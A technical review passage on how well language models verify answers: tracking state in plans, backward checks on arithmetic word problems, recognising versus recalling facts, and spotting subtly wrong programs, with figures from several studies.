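Questions about whether a plan is valid depended mainly on the first ability, as did questions about which actions are possible and what state an action produces. This supports the view that a judge checking a finished plan mostly needs to track the state. The first ability improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, which mattered for questions about which states are reachable at all, barely changed. For these models, then, the main difficulty in planning seems to have shifted from tracking the state to seeing where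 a sequence of actions could lead. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the lack of improvement in the second ability may not extend to the strongest current systems.

Keeping notes in files helped little beyond a chain of thought, with no overall gain for seven of the eight models that could use them. Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a candidate answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time, against 50% for the models' own verdicts, so some of the relevant information was present but unused. This doesn't prove that the models could have given better verdicts, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples.

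There is little direct evidence on how reasoning models' verdicts change with plan length, and Sarrof and colleagues note that few studies have examined plan verification at all. Bohnet and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. On their second Blocksworld set, with up to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro started higher than on the first, at 57.2%, but reached only 79.5% after judging its own plans. Larger problems usually need longer plans, but the final score also depends on how well the model repairs a plan.

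### Unfamiliar words or a lost state

Models can lose track of state even when a task uses only familiar words. GPT-3.5 fell to chance after two swaps in swapping tasks that used apples and bananas. The two versions of the bag domain used the same vocabulary and differed only in whether a redundant action was allowed, yet results on the longest plans differed by about 36 points.

A change in wording can also lower accuracy on its own. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write plans. It wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in the ten domains it had trained on and for none in two unseen domains. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced all names with arbitrary symbols, and also when they only removed timestamps and brackets from the plans, which leaves the state just as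 hard to follow. Such a small model may depend on surface form more than large ones do.

Obscured names affect stronger models less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks with ordinary names and none with obscured ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 and 152. These models were writing plans, so the figures reflect the difficulty of both finding a plan and following one.

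Reasoning models seem to handle strange names partly by reasoning for longer. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did very well on both Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, but that its successful Mystery solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning, far more than ordinary Blocksworld problems took. Longer reasoning would not have helped if the strange words had made the rules unusable. GPT-4 also rejected fewer correct Mystery plans when prompted to reason step by step, so the words probably made tracking harder for it without making the rules unusable.

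## Checking word problems by working backwards

The judges in the previous section went through a plan in the same order as the planner. A judge of a word problem can also work backwards from the answer to a number given in the question. The test has a clear result because the recovered number either matches the given one or doesn't. In 2022 and 2023, researchers turned this idea into a procedure for language models.

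### Repeating a calculation and reversing it

Repeating a calculation is a weak check, as with Wei's 900-digit sum. It catches random slips, such as a miscopied digit, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

Majority voting is the same check on a larger scale: the model answers a question many times, and the most common answer is chosen. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which it fails. (They are not the Jiang and colleagues who had models choose among four of their own answers.) OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was asked for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. It gave the middle number, 23, in 24 of 40 attempts and the correct answer, 21, in the other 16. Forty more attempts would probably have produced the same wrong majority.

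Working backwards settles the question, because 21, 23 and 25 add up to 69, while 23, 25 and 27 add up to 75. This check uses different steps from the solution, so a mistake in one is less likely to recur in the other. It is also easier, since it takes two additions instead of algebra.

Substituting a root into an equation has the same two advantages. Solving x³ + x = 30 takes trial and error or a complicated formula, but it's easy to check that 3 works (27 + 3 = 30) and 4 doesn't (64 + 4 = 68). Models have probably seen many such checks in training. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reproduces web pages that substitute numbers into x + 7 = 10 to show that 3 is a solution and 2 isn't.

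### Long addition

Checking a sum by subtraction is no easier than doing the addition. Suppose a model adds 4,758 and 3,694, forgets to carry the 1 from the units column, and gets 8,442 instead of 8,452. Subtracting 3,694 from 8,442 gives 4,748, which doesn't match 4,758 and so reveals the error. But the subtraction goes through the same four columns, with borrowing in place of carrying, and a judge can make the corresponding mistake. If it borrows for the units column but forgets to take the 1 from the tens column, it gets 4,758 and accepts the wrong sum.

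A complete check of a sum can't be much shorter than the addition itself. Changing any digit of either number changes the sum, so a judge that skips a digit can't always tell a right sum from a wrong one. The work of checking therefore grows with the length of the numbers, as the work of adding does.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) found that models computed simple sums such as 5 + 8 correctly every time but had difficulty detecting errors in such sums. It traced computing and checking to different parts of the network, and found that the computed result was not fully available where the checking took place. A model acting as a judge can therefore compute the right number and still fail to compare it with the answer it is judging.

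### Hiding a number and recovering it

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, proposed a check that leaves the comparison to a program. The model first samples five answers to a question. For each candidate, it rewrites the question and the answer as a statement, such as "He spends 36 hours on TV and reading in 4 weeks". The program then hides one number in the original problem and asks the model to work it out, with the candidate answer as a given. It does this for every number in turn, ten times each. If the problem contains R numbers, cᵣ is the true value of number r, and xₚᵣ(y) is the model's value for it on attempt p given candidate y, then

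score(y) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[xₚᵣ(y) = cᵣ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two values match and 0 if they don't. The candidate with the highest score wins. Since the model doesn't know the hidden number, it can't simply agree with an answer that looks plausible.

Jiang and colleagues use a problem in which Jim watches television for 2 hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week. The task is to find the total hours he spends on both activities over 4 weeks. The right answer is (2 + 1) × 3 × 4 = 36, but a model that leaves out the reading gets 24. The table shows the value each answer implies for each hidden number.

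| Hidden number | True value | Recovered from 36 | Recovered from 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television | 2 | 2 | 1⅓ |
| Times a week | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Weeks | 4 | 4 | 2⅔ |

With one attempt per number, 36 scores three and 24 scores nothing.

Weng and colleagues tested the method on six sets of arithmetic problems (GSM8K, SingleEq, AddSub, MultiArith, AQUA-RAT and SVAMP) and two sets of non-arithmetic questions. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.8% for a single answer to 65.1%. But majority voting alone reached 78.0%, and using the backward scores to choose between the two most common answers added only 0.3 points. On the other five arithmetic sets, the gain over voting was between 0 and 0.4 points.

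The scores carried some information. On the 601 GSM8K questions where the five samples included both right and wrong answers, the method chose the right answer 58.9% of the time. Picking at random among the distinct answers would have succeeded 35.7% of the time, but this baseline is too low because it ignores how often the model gave each answer. A single answer from the model was right on 53.4% of the same questions.

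### Combining backward scores with votes

Jiang and colleagues replaced the rewriting step with a fixed sentence that supplies the candidate answer and asks for the hidden number. They had found that rewriting could change the problem. In one question, twice as many students liked playing music as liked basketball, but the rewritten version replaced music with video games.

They also kept the information in the votes. Let F(y) be candidate y's share of the ordinary answers and B(y) its share of all successful recoveries. Their method, FOBAR, picks the candidate with the highest value of

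F(y)^α × B(y)^(1−α).

The combined score, F^α · B^(1−α), is majority voting when α = 1 and a pure backward check when α = 0. The paper used α = ½. In the problem about three odd numbers, F is 0.4 for 21 and 0.6 for 23. All ten backward attempts recovered 69 from 21 and none recovered it from 23, so B is 1 for 21 and 0 for 23. The combined score is therefore 0.63 for 21, the right answer, and practically 0 for 23.

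The table gives average accuracy over the same six kinds of arithmetic problems, in percent, with standard worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6 | 82.7 | 90.6 |
| Majority vote | 81.4 | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| Weng's method | 75.8 | 83.2 | 90.7 |
| Backward check only | 82.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Votes and backward check | 83.5 | 86.6 | 91.4 |

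The gain over voting shrank from 2.1 points for the weakest model to 0.3 for GPT-4. With more complex worked examples, the gains were 1.8, 1.0 and 0.3 points. Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so the GPT-4 gain could be noise. On GSM8K, where GPT-4 already scored above 94% with voting, the gain came to a handful of questions. Weng's method did worse than voting for all three models, but Weng and colleagues had reported small gains. The two groups used different models, and the rewriting mistakes may explain part of the difference in their results, since a backward check without rewriting did slightly better than voting in this table.

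The check takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues sampled 40 ordinary answers from text-davinci-003 and 10 from each of the other two models, then made eight backward attempts for each combination of hidden number and distinct candidate. A GSM8K question contains 3.8 numbers on average, so each candidate needs about 30 backward attempts. With two candidates, GPT-4 would produce about 60 backward solutions on top of the original 10. Weng's settings require about 190 if all five candidates differ, though Weng and colleagues found that two attempts per number instead of ten still beat a single answer. Jiang and colleagues justify the extra computation by noting that voting stops improving after a certain number of samples, so using it for more votes would gain little.

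GPT-3.5 Turbo's majority answer was wrong on 505 problems. On 211 of them, none of its samples was right, so a better judge could not have fixed those errors. FOBAR cut the number of wrong answers from 505 to 451.

### Recovering a number is often harder than solving

In *Fill in the Blank* (2023), Deb, Oza and colleagues studied number recovery as a task in itself. They gave models a word problem with one number missing, along with the correct answer, and asked for the missing number. GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the original GSM8K problems but recovered 38.6% of the missing numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 58.4% and recovered 10.8%.

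A typical word problem gives every quantity and asks for the result of a few calculations. Hiding one of the quantities turns it into an equation with an unknown in the middle, so working backwards is harder than solving the original problem. The odd-number problem was easy to check because it already amounted to an equation with an unknown. Such problems seem to be a minority. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) identified 171 problems in GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, fewer than one in ten, that can be solved more efficiently by reasoning backward.

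A check can be useful even if right answers often fail it, as long as wrong answers fail it more often. Jiang and colleagues found that models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a correct candidate answer as from a wrong one. By the filtering formula, a successful recovery roughly doubles the odds that the candidate is right. This modest signal is consistent with the modest gains.

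Deb and colleagues made it much easier for GPT-3.5 Turbo to work backwards from a problem's answer to a missing number. Replacing the blank with an x and stating the answer as a fact raised the model's score on GSM8K from 10.8% to 36.1%. Having it also write equations for an outside solver raised the score to 48.7%. The best result, 65.3%, came from sampling several values for the missing number and having the model check each one by solving the original problem forwards.

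### Where the check goes wrong

Some operations give the same result for many inputs, so the original number can't always be recovered from the answer. If 50 children travel in buses that hold 12 each, they need 5 buses, but 5 is also the answer for any other number of children from 49 to 60. A model that works backwards by multiplying 5 by 12 will get 60 instead of 50. If the check hides the 12 instead, dividing 50 by 5 gives 10. The wrong answer 4 may pass this check, because 50 / 4 = 12.5, which a model may round down to 12. Remainders also lose information. If sharing sweets among 5 children leaves 2 over, there could have been 7, 12 or 17 sweets.

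*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more extreme version of this problem. Nobody can reconstruct a whole question from the answer 8, because infinitely many questions have that answer. The paper's remedy is to hide only one part of the question, chosen so that the model can recover it and only one value fits.

Some numbers in a word problem have no effect on the answer. Weng and colleagues give the example of Dana, who earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. The question is how much she earns at the weekend, and the 9 can't be worked out from the answer, $169. Jiang and colleagues expect such numbers to do little harm, because no candidate answer will help to recover them. But a model that wrongly counts Friday will answer $286, and if it counts Friday again when working backwards, it will recover the 9 from the wrong answer and not from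 the right one.

The most serious weakness of working backwards is that the model can misread the question the same way in both directions. In Jim's problem, the wrong answer 24 came from forgetting the time Jim spends reading. If the model forgets it again when working backwards, 24 gives 2 hours, 3 times a week and 4 weeks, which all match the question, while the correct answer, 36, gives 3, 4.5 and 6. The wrong answer then gets a perfect score. Working backwards helps catch mistakes in carrying out a calculation, but is much less useful when the model set up the wrong calculation. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists a separate check for this, in which the judge rebuilds the equation from the question and compares it with the answer. This can catch, for example, an answer that gives a total when the question asks for a remainder. But the same model rebuilds the equation, so it may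 misread the question again.

Working backwards can also miss an answer in the wrong units. In one problem, Joan finds 15 dimes in one pocket and 4 in another, and text-davinci-003 gave her total as 1.9 in some answers and 190 in others. The benchmark's answer is in dollars, but 190 cents is the same amount of money, so both candidates can lead back to the right number of dimes. The backward check scored 190 slightly higher, by 0.57 to 0.43. FOBAR chose 1.9 only because 1.9 led the votes by 0.7 to 0.3.

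For questions that contain no number to hide, Weng and colleagues asked the model whether all the conditions, including the candidate answer, were true together. The gain over a single answer was 0.4 points on commonsense questions and 1.1 on questions about dates, compared with 4.3 on GSM8K. For a task that joins the last letters of several words, Jiang and colleagues hid one word and gave the model two possibilities for it, which scored about a point higher than voting. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) has the model pick out a key condition in the question and build a verification question from it.

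A backward check tests whether an answer fits the problem, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound or that the answer is complete. If a question asks for all solutions of x² = 9, the answer 3 passes substitution even though −3 is missing.

### Backward checks in reasoning models

Later work applied the idea to training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, taught smaller models to write backward questions and solve them alongside the original ones. A separate study by She and colleagues rewarded a model when the hidden part of the problem could be recovered from its answer, which requires no answer key. This raised Qwen3-4B's score by 6.5 points on four sets of competition problems. Using the same test only to choose among answers, without training, raised the score by 9.3 points. Their standard score is the average accuracy of 32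 answers per problem, and a gain over that average doesn't show that the test beats a majority vote.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backward checks on newer models in *BiVerify*, using 170 competition problems. In a backward check, the judge tests the answer against the conditions of the question. If the answer fails, the model revises its solution, with up to four checks in all. A forward check goes through the solution step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models with and without long reasoning.

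| Model | Reasoning | First answer | Backward check | Forward check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | off | 44.1 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | high | 88.8 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | off | 22.9 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | low | 50.6 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 36.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | low | 37.6 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 45.9 |

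The backward check helps in the weaker settings, but its gain almost disappears in the strongest. With the check, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with high reasoning effort gained one of the 19 problems it had got wrong. Turning on the model's reasoning doubled its accuracy, a larger gain than any combination of checks achieved. Across all seven settings that Zou and colleagues tested, the average gain was 8.8 points from the backward check, 15.8 from the forward check and 20.1 from the two combined.

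These gains overstate the models' ability to judge, because both checks used outside programs for algebra and constraint solving and the model got new attempts at the problem. GPT-5.4 mini's large gain from the forward check may come mostly from a second attempt with better tools.

The small gain at high effort fits the suggestion by Lu and colleagues that newer models already check their work while answering. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) lists "Plugging it back in" as a phrase that marks checking in a model's reasoning. But *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the reflections in eight reasoning models confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and that usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classes "Plugging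 it back in, it works" as a check that repairs nothing, though a check that confirms a right answer hasn't failed. If a model has already tried substitution, its remaining wrong answers are probably ones that substitution didn't expose, and a second backward check will tend to miss them too.

Backward methods may be more useful when most candidate answers are wrong, as with the three odd numbers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a separate model to write the reasoning that leads from a question to a given answer, and uses it to select among candidates. This worked where majority voting failed, but unlike Weng's and Jiang's methods, it requires training with known answers.

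## Recognising facts and recalling them

A backward check needs something in the question to test the answer against. "Who wrote this novel?" contains nothing to check against, so a judge without outside help has to rely on the same memory as the generator. Judging should then be no more accurate than generating, because a model that knows the fact could have produced it, and otherwise it can only guess whether an answer is right. Song and colleagues expected no gap between the two on Natural Questions for this reason, and the gap was less than one point.

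This all-or-nothing view of memory makes a prediction that we can compare with later results. Suppose a model knows a share p of the facts, always produces and judges those correctly, and guesses on the rest. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, its accuracy as a verifier would be

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly should therefore verify answers with 70% accuracy. Only a higher score suggests that it recognises facts it can't recall.

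### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody knows how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues made up 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training data consisted of ten paraphrased statements of each fact and contained no questions. A model had to learn from these statements alone both to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

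The experiment used four open model families at two sizes each: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11). Davidson and colleagues scored verification by **balanced accuracy**, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a model that accepts every answer scores 50%. They also asked about each answer in two ways, whether it was correct and whether it was incorrect, because models tend to agree with any suggestion in a prompt.

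In all eight models, verification improved before generation did. For part of the training, a model could verify facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. All-or-nothing memory can't explain this. More training usually closed the gap, and sooner in the larger models, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training sentences, could fall steadily throughout and could not be used to tell when the gap opened or closed.

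The wrong statements in this test may have been easy to reject. Those in the paper's appendix pair an invented answer with a real question, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. A model could do well by accepting any pair of invented names and rejecting any mixture of invented and real ones, without learning which drug goes with which disease. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because a claim about two unrelated invented things is not clearly true or false. Swapping the cures of two invented diseases would be a harder test, and models might then learn to verify the facts later in training.

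### Forgetting and updating

Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from T-REx, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. The models' scores for generating the invented facts fell sharply, while their scores for verifying those facts fell more gradually and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

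*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found a similar pattern after training models on a specialist subject. In one case, the score on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer, fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. But the tests cover different facts, so this doesn't show that the model still recognised the ones it could no longer produce.

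*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found one reason why generation can fail even when the fact is stored in the model. Before any new training, its model got 54 of 422 old facts wrong. For 47 of these, it already ranked the right answer above every other possible answer, but it ranked some continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Giving the model a list of candidate answers rules out such continuations. Part of the gap between recognising and recalling facts may therefore come from the form of the reply rather than the fact itself.

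In the third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training. The models began producing the new answer and effectively stopped producing the old one, but when judging answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that the new sentences did not include any statement that the old answer was false, and that real updates rarely do.

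This is possible because a generator has to choose one answer, while a judge that sees one statement at a time can accept two that conflict. Offering both answers in one prompt and asking which is current would force a choice, but the experiment didn't include this.

An updated model does not always stop generating the old fact. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) updated a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. The model still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of rephrased questions on one set of updated facts and 3.6% on another.

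### Why a weak memory can be enough for judging

Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification needs less exposure because the model only has to choose between two words, rather than pick every token of an answer from its whole vocabulary.

A toy calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1,000 drug names could plausibly fill the blank in "The cure for this disease is …", and the model writes each name with a probability proportional to its weight. The right name has weight k, which grows as the fact appears more often in the training data. One tempting wrong name has weight 20, and the other 998 wrong names have weight 1 each. When the model is instead given two names to choose between, it picks each with a probability proportional to the same weights.

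| Weight of the right name, k | Produces the right name | Picks it over an ordinary wrong name | Picks it over the tempting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 91% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 99% | about 100% | about 100% |

At k = 10, the model names the cure once in a hundred attempts but picks it over an ordinary wrong name nine times out of ten. It needs much more exposure to pick the cure as reliably over the tempting wrong name. Real yes/no judgments are harder than these choices because the model must also decide how strong an association has to be before it says yes.

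Studies of real facts also find that recall depends heavily on exposure. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of 16 models. When a topic was rare or the model small, recall stayed at its lowest level and the models made up references. Recall rose with more common topics and larger models, then levelled off. The curve explained about 60% of the variation.

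Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storing a fact from recalling it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article. They counted it as recalled if the model gave it in answer to questions phrased several ways. When Gemini 3 Pro answered without thinking first, rarity affected recall far more than storage. The model had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, and it recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively.

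Calderon and colleagues also reversed the questions. If an article says that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks for the club and the reverse question for the band. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When the models only had to pick the answer from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Reversing a question seems to hinder producing the name much more than recognising it.

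### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models see in training, so they chose facts that the web covers to different degrees. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they sampled 100 closing values of the S&P 500 share index (high coverage), 50 scores of NBA basketball games (medium) and 40 Mega Millions lottery draws (low). Recent events should also have more coverage than old ones, because the web has grown. They tested whether GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models could state each fact, accept the true value and reject an altered one.

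The results fell into three regimes, in the same order as in the fine-tuning experiments. With too little exposure, the models could neither produce nor verify a fact. With more, they could verify it but often not produce it, and with enough, the two abilities converged. Index values reached the last regime earliest, and lottery numbers didn't fully reach it for any year. This experiment assumes how much exposure the models had, based on the subject and the year, so it supports the account less directly than the invented facts do.

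With the models set to low reasoning effort, the averages over the three subjects look different. The last column gives the prediction of all-or-nothing memory, (1 + p)/2, where p is the model's accuracy at producing the facts.

| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts true value | Rejects altered value | Balanced accuracy | All-or-nothing prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 73% |
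| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

Davidson and colleagues subtract the first column from the balanced accuracy and get a gap of 18 to 39 points for every model. But five of the six models score within two points of what they would get if they recognised only the facts they could produce and guessed at the rest. The sixth, GPT-5.4 nano, accepted more altered values than true ones. These averages are not evidence that the models recognise more than they recall.

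Better evidence comes from facts in the middle regime. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with the 75% that all-or-nothing memory predicts. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about a score from this period, and Alice is right. If the model judges each claim and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's claim 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it accepts or rejects both. Asking the model for the score instead gives the right answer only half the time.

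Refusals also widen the apparent gap. The two smaller GPT-5.4 models refused many of the lottery questions, but no model refused to give a verdict, so a low score for producing facts can partly reflect training not to guess. Some verdicts also relied little on memory. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a set of lottery numbers from 2002 after reasoning that statements in such prompts often match the data they come from.

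Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left every model's accuracy at recalling these facts essentially unchanged. It mostly made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept a value, whether it was true or altered. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 71% of true values and 46% of altered ones at low effort, and 91% and 57% at medium effort.

This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly. But they compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of effort, so the results may differ because most of the benefit comes from the first few steps. The studies also tested different facts. A model trying to recall where Oasis first played can bring up related facts about the band, but it has few related facts to bring up about an index's closing value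 on a given day.

### How tempting the wrong answer is

A judge's score depends on the wrong answers it sees, as in the earlier example of rejecting "Banana" or "London" as the capital of France. Davidson and colleagues measured this effect by asking models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US chart of popular songs. The false claims named either a random song from the top ten or the song that had held that rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

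When a claim named a song from a neighbouring week, the odds that the model would reject it fell by roughly 40% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks. Davidson and colleagues interpret it as a trace of the multi-verse state, in which the model still accepts an outdated chart. However, a model that remembers a song's rank but not the exact week would make the same mistake without holding any outdated belief. GPT-5.4's errors more often involved past weeks, which fits the outdated-chart explanation better, while Gemini 3 Flash's errors were about equally common in both directions, which fits imprecise memory of the week.

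Partial memory also gives a judge an advantage on numbers, because a judge may need to remember less than a generator. A model that remembers only one of the five numbers in a lottery draw can't state the draw, but it can reject any claim that changes that number. The altered draws changed two of the five numbers.

### A supplied answer and the model's own guess

In all of these tests, someone else supplied the right answer, but a model that filters its own answers has to come up with it first. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. They also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to score the answers, and then added the right answer wherever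 the model had failed to produce it. The table gives the average for the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's single answer, taking the likeliest word each time | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| Classifier's choice among the 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Classifier's choice, with the right answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect judge's choice among the 1,000 | 44.3% |

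A model scored 2.5 points higher when a classifier chose among its own answers than when it gave a single answer. A further 8.3 points were available, but most of that gain required someone else to add the right answer to the list. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, so this isn't pure self-verification. But in every setting, the models' own judgements also ranked answers better than their probabilities of generating those answers did.

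The last row shows that on many questions the classifier preferred a wrong answer even though the right one was among the 1,000. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the model had only guessed the right answer. The wrong answers a model generates are also ones it is likely to judge correct. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The right answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared among its 1,000 samples. When judging candidates, the model gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% chance of being correct. It gave "BMW engines", a less plausible answer, only 25%.

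Davidson and colleagues suggest that Natural Questions shows no gap between recognising and recalling facts because its questions concern facts well covered in training, for which the two abilities have already converged. That can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen-2 models with at least 1.5 billion parameters answered only 14–41% of the questions correctly, so they evidently hadn't mastered many of the facts.

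How Song and colleagues measured the gap probably matters more. Filtering a model's samples doesn't help with facts that the model never produces or always produces. Between these extremes, where the model recognises facts better than it recalls them, the right answer may be too rare among its samples for filtering to help much, even if the same judge would do well on candidates supplied by a user.

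The filter should still help with facts that a model produces about half the time, so probably either Natural Questions contains few such facts or the judge can't reject plausible wrong answers. The TriviaQA results of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues support the second explanation, because selection helped much there only when the wrong candidates were easy to rule out.

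## Judging programs by reading them

A model judging trivia answers can rely only on its memory. When it judges a short program, the prompt usually contains everything it needs, because the task description specifies what the program should do and the code determines what it does. But accepting a program means claiming that it works on every allowed input, including those the model hasn't tried, while a single failing input is enough to reject it.

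Suppose the task is to write a function that reads a string of the brackets < and > and returns True if every opening bracket has a corresponding closing bracket. A model might write this:

```
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    return brackets.count("<") == brackets.count(">")
```

The function only compares the number of opening brackets with the number of closing ones.

| Input | Right answer | Function's answer |
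|---|---|---|
| `<>` | True | True |
| `<<><>>` | True | True |
| `<` | False | False |
| `<>>` | False | False |
| `><` | False | True |

The function passes the first four tests, which are the kind most people would think of. It fails the last one, where the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but the closing bracket comes first. To find this error by reading, a judge has to ask whether equal numbers are enough and look for a string that shows they aren't. A correct function keeps a running count of open brackets and returns False if the count ever drops below zero or doesn't end at zero.

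In *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 accepted a program that checked only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. It explained that equal counts meant every opening bracket had a partner. When asked to write the function itself, it correctly required the closing bracket to come after the opening one, so on this task it wrote better than it judged.

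### Counterfeit programs

Gu and colleagues define a **counterfeit** as a wrong program that a model was fairly likely to write and that passes a weak check. They sampled programs from three code models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) and removed the obvious failures. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of a large set of tests. On interview problems from the website LeetCode, it had to finish in time without crashing. On ODEX, which tests knowledge of Python libraries, it only had to be valid Python and under 500 characters long. The evaluation data contained five correct programs and five counterfeits for each problem, so guessing scores 50%.

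Most judges accepted too many counterfeits. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored about 60% on HumanEval and ODEX, and did much better on correct programs than on counterfeits. They scored this low even though all three reasoned before answering and the two open models took a majority vote over ten verdicts. A judge that scores 60% might accept 80% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones, in which case filtering with it would multiply the odds that a program is correct by only 1.33. GPT-4 scored about 80% and didn't lean towards accepting. If it accepted 80% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, filtering would multiply the odds by four.

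The models also misread what counterfeits do. The researchers gave them a program and an input, without the task description, and asked for the output. Where a counterfeit gives a wrong output, models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted the correct program's output instead, sometimes more often than the real one. GPT-4 made this mistake less often, but it did misread a function named `correct_bracketing` that returned False whenever its input contained a closing bracket. GPT-4 decided that this rule didn't apply to "()" because the closing bracket came after the opening one. The name probably revealed what the function was meant to do.

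Models were also poor at repairing their own programs. Gu and colleagues told a model only that its program was wrong, then compared its repair with a fresh attempt. The best result came from DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, where repair beat a fresh attempt on only 35 of 81 problems. In every other setting, repair did worse than a fresh attempt on a strong majority of problems. Similarly, GPT-4's critiques of its own puzzle answers had helped little more than fresh attempts.

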